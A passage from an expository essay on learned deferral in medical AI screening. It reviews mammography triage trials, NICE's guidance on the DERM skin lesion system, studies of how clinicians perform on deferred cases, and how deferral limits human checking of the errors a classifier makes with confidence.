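All of this gain must come from the exams that people read. OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and that standard reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 of them in exams that the software had closed. If the programme had closed the low-scoring exams and read the others in the standard way, it would have found 187 cancers, compared with 198 under standard reading, with the same saving in readings.

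Among the exams that people read under both strategies, radiologists found 54 cancers only with AI support and 13 only without it. Two pairs of radiologists working under the same conditions will each find some cancers that the other pair misses, but in roughly equal numbers. The wide gap here suggests that something about AI-supported reading helped, possibly the marks on the images, the knowledge that the exam was in the riskier third, or a greater readiness to recall.

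The recall figures partly support the last of these, since the whole increase from 4.8% to 5.5% also came from exams that people read. The published rates imply about 1,720 recalls under the AI strategy, or 15% of the women whose exams a radiologist read. Compared with standard reading, the programme would recall about 220 more women and find 30 more cancers. That is close to the existing yield, since about 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

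The trial allowed a relative increase in recalls of up to 5%. The actual increase was 14.8%, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 9.0%, is above the margin. The AI strategy therefore failed the recall test that the investigators had set in advance. (AuntMinnie reported that it passed, but the trial's abstract says otherwise.)

Results in AITIC also differed by type of imaging. Among the roughly 17,300 women who had ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. The other 14,000 or so had *tomosynthesis*, in which a computer combines images taken from several angles into views of thin slices of the breast. In this group, detection and recalls stayed about the same, while readings fell by 65.5%.

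Because of its paired design, AITIC can't repeat MASAI's main comparison. If either strategy led to a woman's diagnosis, her doctors treated her, so nobody can know whether the other strategy would have left her with an interval cancer. The trial's count of 252 cancers also leaves out any that both strategies missed, even if they appear a year later.

The parallel standard reading made it ethically easier to test closing exams. But radiologists may read differently when they know colleagues are reading the same exams, and the trial could not test a programme without that protection. AuntMinnie reports that the investigators called for further work on the legal and safety questions raised by leaving exams unread.

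### Skin lesions in the English health service

England's health service has also approved the use of AI to assess skin lesions while it gathers evidence. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and devices, published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* in 2025. The guidance allows remote skin assessment services to use a system called DERM to assess and triage lesions in adults referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the recommendation is conditional, and services have three years to show whether DERM works well enough and is worth its cost. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

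Neil Daly, founder and chief executive of the company that makes DERM, goes further in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, saying that health service organisations may deploy it "autonomously". This is the manufacturer's reading of the guidance, not a trial result.

Daly also reports an exception for patients with skin types V and VI, the darkest on the Fitzpatrick scale. NICE recommends that a dermatologist review these patients after DERM has assessed them. This works as a simple deferral rule based on skin type, not on the software's confidence. The rejector that Madras and colleagues trained on criminal records used a defendant's age in a similar way, but it learned to do so from records of who had been right.

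### Routing by score and routing by a trained rejector

PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC all route exams by the AI's own score. PRAIM set its thresholds from past exams to produce a chosen share of tags and warnings. MASAI and AITIC used whole-number thresholds on a scale that divides exams into tenths. None of the three trained a rejector on records of which exams radiologists get right and wrong, so their results are evidence about sorting exams by suspicion and don't show that learning to defer works in a clinic.

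The difference would matter if two hospitals used the same software, but radiologists at one found most of the cancers in exams that scored 7, while those at the other found almost none and raised many false alarms. A fixed threshold would treat these exams the same way at both hospitals, whereas a trained rejector would send them to the radiologists at the first and close them at the second.

Score routing and learned deferral can also handle the most suspicious exams differently. A rule that compares accuracy may let the AI recall a woman by itself, as in Leibig and colleagues' replay. The trials instead gave these exams extra human attention, through a warning in PRAIM and a second reader in MASAI. This makes sense when the aim is to place readers where the cancers are. In MASAI, cancers were about 70 times as common among exams with a score of 10 as among the rest, so a second reading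 was far more useful for those exams, almost regardless of who did it. Knowing each radiologist's weaknesses would have changed little about which exams should get a second reader.

The choice between one reader and none is harder to make from the score alone, because it depends on how many cancers a radiologist would find among the low-scoring exams and how many false alarms she would raise. CoDoC's formula weighs these two quantities.

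No published trial seems to have used a trained rejector to route patients' exams as they came in. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC in what it called "a hypothetical medical setting". Three years later, Sun and colleagues ran their test on past exams.

The trials have nevertheless produced some of the data that such a rejector would need. AITIC has an AI score, a standard human verdict and an outcome for each of its 31,301 exams, including those the AI strategy closed. MASAI's control group can't yet be used for this, because the investigators never ran the software on those exams. PRAIM has scores and verdicts for far more women, but many of its radiologists had seen the AI's output before they decided, so their verdicts don't show how they would have read the exams without it.

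Researchers could use AITIC's records to fit a CoDoC-style rule and compare it with the fixed cut-off at 7 for the same number of readings. They could also check whether ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis need different thresholds. A prospective trial could give the fixed cut-off to one group of women and the trained rule to another, with the same software and radiologists in both, so that any difference in the results would come from the rejector.

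## How experts perform when they see only deferred cases

Replays assume that an expert's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases reach her. Training a rejector relies on the same assumption when her accuracy is estimated from an archive in which she read every case.

A replay of archived readings assumes that a radiologist's chance of being right on a given case x, written q(x), is the same whichever rejector r chooses the cases she sees. Radiologists will make more errors per 100 deferred exams than per 100 ordinary ones because deferred exams are harder, but a replay already accounts for that. The assumption fails if a radiologist would spot a certain tumour in a normal day's reading but miss it in a day of deferred exams, or the other way round. Her accuracy is then q(x, r), and the archive gives its value only for the rule that sends her every case.

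### A different mix of cases

People searching images miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in the breast screening service of an urban hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 exams with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the exams showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workflow than in the session. Prevalence was not the only difference, though, since no woman's care depended on the answers in the session.

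In laboratory studies, the effect appears when about 10% or fewer of the images contain targets. Observers also become quicker to answer that no target is present. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target start to require stronger evidence before reporting one.

A gate-keeper system makes cancer more common among the exams radiologists read. In AITIC, radiologists found 20 cancers per 1,000 exams they read under the AI strategy, compared with about 6 under standard reading. On this account, deferral should help radiologists find cancers, and replays would understate its benefit. The gain may be small, because 2% is still well within the range considered rare, and readers who demand less evidence also raise more false alarms. A system that also decides suspicious exams itself, like the one Leibig and colleagues simulated, leaves cancer about as rare as before, so it should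 not bring this gain.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found the opposite pattern when they gave people only deferred cases. They first examined which kinds of case three deferral methods hand over: one that uses only the classifier's confidence, one that compares that confidence with a model of human error, and the surrogate loss that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues designed for large data sets. One task was to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, a condition that appeared in 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

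When a system defers a rare condition disproportionately often, the expert sees a more even mix of cases with and without it. If collapsed lungs were equally rare among the new X-rays, 32 of every 1,000 would show the condition, and 12 to 15 of those 32 would be among the 100 deferred. The expert would then see the condition in 12% to 15% of her cases instead of 3%.

To get a lopsided mix of deferred cases, Pesenti and colleagues removed some examples of one class from the training data for three other tasks. On photographs of galaxies, that class rose from about half of the deferred cases to about 90% with two of the methods and to 67% with the third. If a system defers 10% of cases, a class can make up 90% of the deferred cases only if it makes up at least 9% of all cases. Breast cancer occurs in about 6 per 1,000 women, so at that deferral rate it could make up at most about 6% of the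 deferred exams.

In the second part of the study, 226 lay participants each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The instructions said an AI model had deferred all 150 because it rated a human decision as safer. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups saw images from the same two pools of 135, so the groups differed only in the mix. Participants did not learn whether their answers were right.

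Participants did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common, whereas the prevalence effect would have made them do worse on the rarer kind. They were right on 62% of smooth galaxies when most galaxies were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare, although the difference between 72% and 79% could be due to chance. The pattern was the same for non-smooth galaxies, where the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.9 times as high with the even mix as when most galaxies were non-smooth.

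Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either lopsided mix. In the lopsided mixes, accuracy rose on the rare kind of galaxy and fell on the common kind. An analysis that weighted both kinds equally found no overall difference, so the lower overall accuracy doesn't mean that participants became worse at telling galaxies apart. They seem to have chosen the rare answer too readily. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies called about 51 of the 135 smooth ones non-smooth, although the set contained only 15 non-smooth galaxies.

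Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the *test-taker's effect*. A student who has answered "B" four times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt the fifth "B" because she expects the answers to vary. In the lopsided groups, participants who switched to the other answer were less often right when the switch followed a long run of identical answers. The group with the even mix showed no such decline.

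At least part of this pattern would appear even if nobody noticed the runs. When most galaxies are smooth, most long runs are of the answer "smooth", so they end with a switch to "non-smooth". About 51 "non-smooth" answers were wrong and at most 15 were right, so that answer was right less than a quarter of the time. The explanation therefore needs a direct test, for example by telling some participants what mix to expect.

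The result is also hard to apply to clinicians. The participants were not experts, worked for about ten minutes and had no reason to expect one kind of galaxy more than the other. The researchers had removed unclear images, which a real deferral system would be especially likely to defer. A radiologist knows that most women don't have cancer, so a run of normal exams shouldn't surprise her. But it might if she believes the AI sends her only doubtful exams. She would then raise more false alarms on healthy women, who would still be the large majority of her cases.

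The two effects should lead to different errors, and a trial could measure both by placing the same exams in a routine mix and in a deferred mix. Evans and colleagues came closest to such a trial with radiologists, but they compared a routine mix with one in which half the exams showed cancer, a proportion no screening system would produce.

### What the expert knows about the deferral

The message that comes with a case can also affect the answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied this by asking people whether there was an animal in photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model deferred about 1% of the images, using two thresholds on its score to select those on which it was least reliable.

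In the experiment, 198 online participants each judged 80 deferred images. With each image, they were shown that the model had deferred, what the model had predicted, both or neither. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when shown neither and 61.9% when shown only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder, but the study did not record response times.

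Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The model was right on exactly half of the chosen images. On those, participants mostly gave the same answer without seeing it, so showing the model's answer on its own raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points compared with no note. On the other half, participants were already guessing, and the model's answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. This supports the designs of Leibig and colleagues and of CoDoC, which hide the classifier's output on deferred cases.

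The gain from the deferral note may not carry over to those designs. Participants saw the note on half of their images, so they could save their effort for those. In a working deferral system, every case that reaches the expert has been deferred, and she can't concentrate harder than usual on all of them. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise. They also tested two specialists who worked with the Serengeti images. The note helped both, though their overall results differed slightly from those of the lay participants.

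The experiment also shows that deferring cases based on the model's confidence may gain little. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images that the system deferred. With that mix, these participants would have been right on about 60%, so deferring would have raised accuracy by about two percentage points on those images, which made up 1% of the collection.

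The one direct test with clinicians had a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), several of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw the model's estimates for all three conditions. For the other group, the system replaced estimates likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

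The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which estimates to withhold. They withheld every wrong estimate and some correct ones, as an imperfect rejector might. About 11% of the withheld estimates were correct. The table covers only the decisions for which the system withheld the estimate or would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
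| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

If the assumption held, the last column would match the first. It does for unneeded treatments, but clinicians who read that the model had deferred left out more of the treatments patients needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the message to mean the condition was absent. After the three cases without AI, the clinicians who would see this message had to tick a box confirming that the model might or might not suspect the condition, so a simple explanation may not be enough to prevent this misreading. Clinicians may also have left out treatments because the estimates still on the screen drew their attention to the other conditions. They rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred than when there was no AI.

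Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not be the reason. Every clinician treated the three patients without AI first, so the order of the cases could account for some of the difference between the first and last columns. The deferral was also only partial, since the clinicians still saw the model's estimates for the patient's other conditions. A radiologist who receives a whole exam with no AI output wouldn't have those estimates to distract her, but she might still draw conclusions from being sent the exam.

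Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, report a more encouraging result. Their 196 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear or boat. The system estimated how likely a person was to recognise each image and delegated it when that likelihood exceeded the model's own confidence. One group received delegated images and knew why, another received them without knowing why, and a control group received images chosen at random. Both groups with delegated images were more accurate and more satisfied than the control group, and the combination of person and model performed better than either alone.

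The system had picked images that people were likely to recognise, so the participants should have scored higher even if delegation didn't make them better at recognising a given image. The comparison between the two delegation groups is more informative, because both worked on the same kind of images. Accuracy and satisfaction did not differ between people who knew of the delegation and people who didn't.

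Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do the task. People who received delegated images had higher self-efficacy, which was associated with better performance and greater satisfaction. Better performance may also raise self-efficacy, since people who find that they can recognise the images will feel more capable.

The contrast with the Serengeti study suggests that an expert's work depends on the kind of rejector. A rule based only on the model's confidence sends her the cases where that confidence is low, including many that are hard for everyone. A rule that also takes her strengths into account sends her more cases that she can settle, which should make her work more accurate and perhaps more satisfying. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues report in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and AI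 together did better when the AI delegated to the people, but not when the people delegated to the AI.

### A day of difficult cases

Routine cases give a radiologist some rest between difficult ones, and a deferral system removes many of them. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for untagged exams. If these medians were averages and 60% of exams had the tag, 100 exams would take 36 minutes and include 40 of the more demanding untagged ones. A radiologist who read only untagged exams would read 72 in the same time, or 80% more. The effect on her fatigue therefore depends on whether the programme shortens her reading sessions or fills them with more deferred exams.

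Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that takes fatigue into account. They describe the expert's accuracy by a curve that rises briefly as she warms up and then declines. Her position on the curve depends on the number of cases she has received in the session, which they write as ρ. For a session of 100 cases, one of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five deferrals and then follows

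accuracy = 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (ρ − 37.5)))

By this formula, her accuracy is 96% after 20 deferred cases, 83% after 40 and 73% after 60. Each deferral lowers her accuracy on every later case. Suppose she has read 20 cases and the system will send her 40 more. If it adds one now, she reads each of those 40 one position later, with slightly lower accuracy. These drops add up to the difference between her accuracy after 20 cases and after 60, or about 0.23 expected errors. The extra case is therefore worth deferring only if she is at least 23 percentage points more likely than the model to get it right. Near the end of the session, an extra deferral adds far fewer expected errors because few cases remain.

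The system of Zhang and colleagues learns to account for these later effects while keeping the total number of deferrals within set limits. It was more accurate than standard methods at the same coverage. But the experts were all simulated, and their fatigue followed exactly the kind of curve the method was designed for, so it was likely to do well. The simulation also treats easy and hard cases as equally tiring and doesn't let the expert recover until the next session. It therefore accounts for the number of cases she reads but not for the change in their difficulty, which is the main way deferral changes her work.

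The rejector that Mou and colleagues built uses a *recurrent network*, which carries information from one case to the next, instead of assuming a curve in advance. For each new case, the network receives the image and whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. If she has been making mistakes, the system can keep more cases for the model.

Most of their evidence also comes from simulated experts. For chest X-rays, they took the pattern of decline from a study of radiology trainees and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also ran a small test on real answers, 200 from each of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Compared with a standard rejector, theirs raised the system's accuracy by 3.8 and 1.8 percentage points for two of the people. The 0.8-point gain for the third could be due to chance.

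Mou and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the usual pattern of decline over a session, which the system had learned in training. Without information about the expert's recent answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when her accuracy dropped in a way not seen in the training data.

Even the test with real answers relies on the replay assumption. The three people had labelled every photograph, so their decline reflects labelling all 200. If the system had kept half of the photographs, they might have tired more slowly. The rejector would then have held back cases from someone who was still accurate.

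Such a mistake can persist, because the system can check the expert's answers only on the cases it sends her. As her accuracy falls, it sends her fewer cases and gets less evidence of whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the record of her errors to monitor her, and recommend using the record only for deferral decisions.

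### A rule that changes its own training data

The derivation of the optimal rule assumed that the choice to defer one case or not has no effect on any other case. If the expert's accuracy depends on the mix of cases, the message or the workload, that assumption is false, and comparing the model and the expert one case at a time can't identify the best rule.

The earlier example with three types of case shows how this can go wrong. When the expert read every case, she was right on 90% of type B cases and the model on 80%, so the rule defers all type B cases, and the system should make 74 errors per 1,000 cases. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that seeing only type B cases lowers her accuracy on them to 78%. The system then makes 98 errors, more than the 94 the model would make alone.

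Retraining on the new records doesn't solve the problem. The expert now looks worse than the model on every type, so the retrained rule never defers. If the programme has her read everything again, her accuracy on type B returns to 90%, and the next retraining restores the first rule. Each rule is correct for the records it was trained on but wrong once it is in use, because the expert's accuracy changes with the cases she is given.

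A better rule may have to send her some cases that the model handles more accurately than she does. Suppose that adding 100 type A cases to her 200 type B cases raises her accuracy on type B to 86%. She makes 5 errors on those type A cases, where the model would have made 2, but her errors on type B fall from 44 to 28. The system's total falls from 98 errors to 85, though she has to read 100 more cases. If some of those cases are a random sample of the ones the AI would otherwise close, her readings can also serve as an audit.

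An archive can't be used to calculate how much the mix of exams affects a particular group of radiologists, so a programme has to measure their accuracy again once the deferral rule is running. It can lower the number of exams it sends them in small steps and measure accuracy at each one, or give similar radiologists different mixes at the same time. Both approaches provide new readings only for exams that still reach a radiologist. If the system closes every exam of a certain kind, the programme can't find out whether its radiologists have become better or worse at reading that kind.

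Further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. If deferral makes radiologists miss more, as it did the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the first re-estimates will show a normal rate of false alarms but undercount missed cancers.

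## What it means to check a model, and what deferral removes

New measurements of the experts' accuracy cover only part of a deferral system, because the classifier settles most of the cases and its accuracy can change too. *Checking* a model means finding its errors without relying on the model's own estimate of its reliability. Whether an expert can do this depends on the job the programme gives her.

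### Four jobs for a human expert

A *resolver* decides the cases that the system hands over. A *reviewer* reads the model's answer on a case and may overturn it, as the radiologists in PRAIM could. An *auditor* estimates how often the model is wrong. To do this, she needs the true answers for a representative sample of the cases the model decides. A *supervisor* uses such estimates to adjust the thresholds or switch the system off.

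A radiologist who reads every exam alongside the software's marks informally checks the software in three ways. If the software starts marking old surgical scars as tumours, she overrules it, gets a rough idea of how often this happens, and complains to someone who can change the settings.

Under deferral, human experts still resolve the cases the AI sends them, but they no longer review the cases it closes. If the design also hides the classifier's answer from them, as CoDoC does, they can't review its answers on deferred cases either. Auditing and supervision remain possible, but a programme has to set them up separately because they are no longer part of the daily reading.

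The deferred cases are a poor basis for an audit. In the earlier example with three types of case, the optimal rule defers type B, on which the model is wrong 20% of the time. It closes types A and C, on which the model is wrong in 54 of 800 cases, or 6.8%. If the programme stores the model's hidden answers on deferred cases and later compares them with the truth, it will find the 20% error rate, but that rate could stay the same while the error rate on closed cases doubled. The rejector that Mou and colleagues built tracks the expert's accuracy using the cases she receives, but no similar record of the classifier's accuracy builds up on the cases it closes.

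### The argument and its exceptions

The argument that deferral removes the check has four premises:

1. A check needs a route to the model's errors that does not depend on the model's own estimate of its reliability.
2. A reader finds errors only in the cases she reads.
3. The system chooses those cases by its own estimate.
4. Confident errors are the ones that this estimate gets wrong.

If all four hold, the expert can't find the confident errors. None of them holds without exception, though.

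The first premise draws on research into *unknown unknowns*, the errors that a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) contrasts them with *known unknowns*, errors made with low confidence. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the training images, so the classifier labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Methods that ask people to label only the images the classifier is least certain about miss the white dogs. Finding them requires true labels for images the classifier is confident about.

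Those answers don't have to come from a person. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes hand-written rules that raise an alarm when a model's output makes no sense, such as when an object in a video briefly disappears. The rules caught errors that the model made with confidence as high as the 94th percentile, which uncertainty-based monitoring would have missed. A screening programme could similarly flag any exam that the system files as normal although the woman has reported a lump, but a rule catches only the kind of error its author thought of.

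Follow-up is an exception to the second premise, because it can find errors in exams that nobody read. It revealed about half of the cancers in the British data of Warren and colleagues. But follow-up is slow and gives a weak signal. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, about 600 have cancer, and at the main setting of Leibig and colleagues, the model would file about 18 of those exams as normal. If a fault doubled that number and all the extra cancers surfaced within two years, they would be hard to notice, because about 176 interval cancers would occur anyway at the rate in MASAI's control group, and chance typically moves such a count by about 13. A radiologist would also have to review the old images, because some interval cancers were not visible at screening and so were not errors.

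The third premise describes a confidence threshold exactly, but it fits a separately trained rejector less well. The rejector's training records include cases where the classifier was confident and wrong while the expert was right. If the rejector also receives the image, it can learn to send similar cases to the expert. This is the best reason to expect learned deferral to be safer than a threshold. Some methods also defer rare conditions far more often than common ones, as Pesenti and colleagues found with collapsed lungs. Even so, when the model handled 90% of cases, it kept more than half of the X-rays showing collapsed lungs.

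A trained rejector's independence depends on its inputs. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five uncertainty measures on about 100,000 photographs of the retina, of which 3% showed the eye disease glaucoma. In one of the learned methods, a small second network chose which images to defer, using the outputs of an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained classifiers. It mostly learned to defer images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifiers had them right. Good deferral raises accuracy on the images the system keeps. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise to the images, that accuracy fell at every deferral rate, because the network was deferring images the classifiers had right and keeping ones they had wrong. A threshold on the best uncertainty measure still worked with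 the noise.

This second network never saw the images, so it had little independence to begin with. Both learned methods also used a fixed penalty for deferring instead of an expert's recorded answers, so the test doesn't show how much a rejector gains from information about where a particular expert does better.

Doku reports a similar weakness outside medicine, in a detector he trained to pick out the film ratings that a recommendation model would get badly wrong. Given one bad error and one ordinary case, the detector ranked the bad error higher 71% of the time on its training data, but only 61% to 62% of the time on new data, where chance is 50%. Some of that drop may be ordinary overfitting, but a rejector trained on past errors still gives only partial protection against new ones.

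The exception to the fourth premise is good *calibration*, which means confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Confident errors are then rare, and the estimate is correct on average, although it doesn't identify which 2% are wrong. Recalibrating a poor score doesn't necessarily help identify the errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that if recalibration keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, a system that closes the most confident 60% closes exactly the same cases as before. In their tests on photographs, averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and brought the largest improvement.

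Older benchmarks suggest that it is hard to rank cases better by confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine confidence scores on six medical data sets and found that no advanced method consistently beat the classifier's ordinary softmax output. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found the same across a wider range of methods and causes of error. A model's accuracy also doesn't show how many of its errors it makes with high confidence. In *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022), two kinds of model predicted students' success about equally well, but one made more of its errors with high confidence.

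A low error rate can also be misleading when almost everyone is healthy. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images in plain language. Each model judged whether a slice of a brain MRI scan showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and rated its confidence numerically. On slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold kept the error rate among the accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. At a 10% error limit, one model could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and every other model for at most 2.5%.

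On healthy volunteers, by contrast, one model met the 5% limit and another met a 20% limit without deferring anything, because both usually answered "no". On the patients, the first recognised only 42% of the slices with marked abnormalities, and the second only 4%. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that a test on healthy brains would make a deferral system look safest with the models that miss the most tumours.

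They also found that one model's confidence depended on which answer it gave and carried almost no information about whether that answer was correct. Its confidence averaged 0.97 for "tumour" answers and 0.905 for "no tumour" answers, whether they were right or wrong. None of the eight models was accurate at this task, and the result may not apply to the scores of specialised screening software.

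The problem with healthy populations does apply to screening. At the main setting in Leibig and colleagues' study, the system files 3% of cancers as normal, and these make up about 0.03% of the exams it closes. If it filed 12% of cancers as normal, the error rate among closed exams would still be only about 0.1%.

With these exceptions, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that an expert who resolves only deferred cases can't find the errors in closed ones. The programme learns about those errors late, from follow-up, or through some other method it has set up to find them. How much harm this does depends on how many errors there are and whether anyone can predict their number.

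### A well-calibrated model

In the three-type example, the optimal rule leaves 74 errors per 1,000 cases. The expert makes 20 of them, on type B. The AI makes the other 54, in cases that it closes and nobody checks.

| Type | Closed cases per 1,000 | Model's confidence | Unseen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 98% | 14 |
| C | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Both | 800 | | 54 |

Only the 14 errors on type A are confident errors in the usual sense. The 40 on type C are known unknowns. The system decides those cases itself despite the model's low confidence, because the expert would be right even less often. A learned rule can therefore leave many unseen errors that aren't caused by overconfidence. A confidence threshold would have sent type C to the expert first.

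If the confidence figures are right, a supervisor can calculate the 54 errors in advance without a reader, as 2% of 700 plus 40% of 100. The expert shouldn't take over these cases either, because she would make 80 errors on them. The argument is correct here, but the loss is modest. The programme doesn't know which 54 patients have a wrong answer, and it gets no warning if the calculation stops being accurate.

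### A new scanner

Suppose the hospital then replaces its X-ray machine, and the model's accuracy on type A falls from 98% to 90% while its confidence scores stay the same. It now makes 70 errors on type A, so the closed cases contain 110 errors and the whole system makes 130. If the new machine doesn't affect the expert, she would make only 100 errors by reading every case herself. The optimal rule would now send her type A as well, but the system still sends her the same 200 type B cases, and nothing in them has changed.

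A real change of scanner may leave more evidence. If it pushes scores toward the middle of the scale, the system defers more exams and the staff will notice the extra work. If it pushes scores toward the low end, the system files more exams as normal, and staff are less likely to complain about a lighter workload. A fault that affects every type of case would also lower the classifier's accuracy on deferred cases, so a programme that stores the hidden answers could detect it there.

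Researchers call such a change between training and use a *distribution shift*. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under an arbitrary shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or sometimes declines to answer. Deferral is therefore a good response to a new scanner in theory, but the system has to defer the right cases, and the shift may have made the score that selects them less reliable.

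In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured that damage on satellite images. They trained simple classifiers on top of 16 existing image networks, then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images. On clean images, abstaining on the 10% of images where the classifier was least confident raised accuracy on the rest. As the images got worse, this gain shrank to about zero and, for a few networks, became a small loss. Recalibrating on clean images made no difference under cloud. A different type of classifier roughly halved the miscalibration under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

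The same weakness appears with medical images, though less uniformly. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. Abstention fell further short of the best possible result than it had on familiar images. On the same collection, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that an ensemble designed to handle shifts in the data did best at choosing which images to reject. With a competing method, accuracy fell as the system rejected more images. When Wundram and Baumgartner tested their models on retinal photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none classified the photographs acceptably, so there was no point in choosing which photographs to defer.

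One encouraging result comes from *DeferredSeg*, which tested its system on prostate MRI scans from four centres, leaving each centre out of training in turn. The version with three experts drew the most accurate outlines at every left-out centre and deferred only about 6% of the pixels. However, overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors remained in the pixels the system kept.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing deferral on something other than the model's confidence, such as how far a new image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. That may work better as an alarm for the supervisor than as a rejector, because an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily one that the classifier gets wrong. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, found that models trained to recognise the scanner were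 better at spotting images with unfamiliar characteristics but worse at deciding when a classifier of fetal anatomy should abstain.

A supervisor can also check a model for problems before the new scanner arrives. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) altered chest X-rays to look as if another scanner had taken them. For every model and scanner tested, the simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall. Changing the scanner affected performance more than changing the patients' sex did.

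### A blind spot in both parts

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term "silent failures" for classifier errors that the confidence score fails to catch. A new scanner can cause them, as can a form of disease that was missing from the training images.

The classifier and rejector can share the same blind spot because they often learn from the same archive. If the archive contains no example of a rare tumour, the classifier may score it as normal tissue, and the rejector has no record of the classifier failing on it. A radiologist might easily recognise the tumour, but the system doesn't send her the exam. The remedy is to have a person read some of the exams that the system closes without a radiologist.

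A fault in the reference standard is harder to discover. In CoDoC's New York data, the standard was a biopsy, which usually follows a radiologist's suspicion. Suppose radiologists regularly overlook one kind of faint tumour. The archive then lists those exams as healthy, the classifier learns to clear them, and the rejector's records show the classifier as correct. Calibration measured on the archive also looks good. Having radiologists read the closed exams wouldn't help much, because their own misses created the fault. The programme would need follow-up or a different test, such as MRI.

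When a blind spot comes from gaps in the training data, the errors tend to cluster, so finding one can lead to others. In an early approach, Attenberg and colleagues had people search for errors that a model made with high confidence, in a game-like setting. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that the errors people found followed patterns.

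Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which cases to check. Their method takes only the cases the model answered confidently and groups them by similarity in features and confidence. It first obtains the true answer for one case from each group. It then returns more often to groups that have produced errors, while still trying groups it has sampled little. Each error found counts as a gain, minus the cost of obtaining the true answer. The method needs no access to the model's workings or training data, so a hospital could in principle apply it to software it has bought.

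### A history that the image doesn't show

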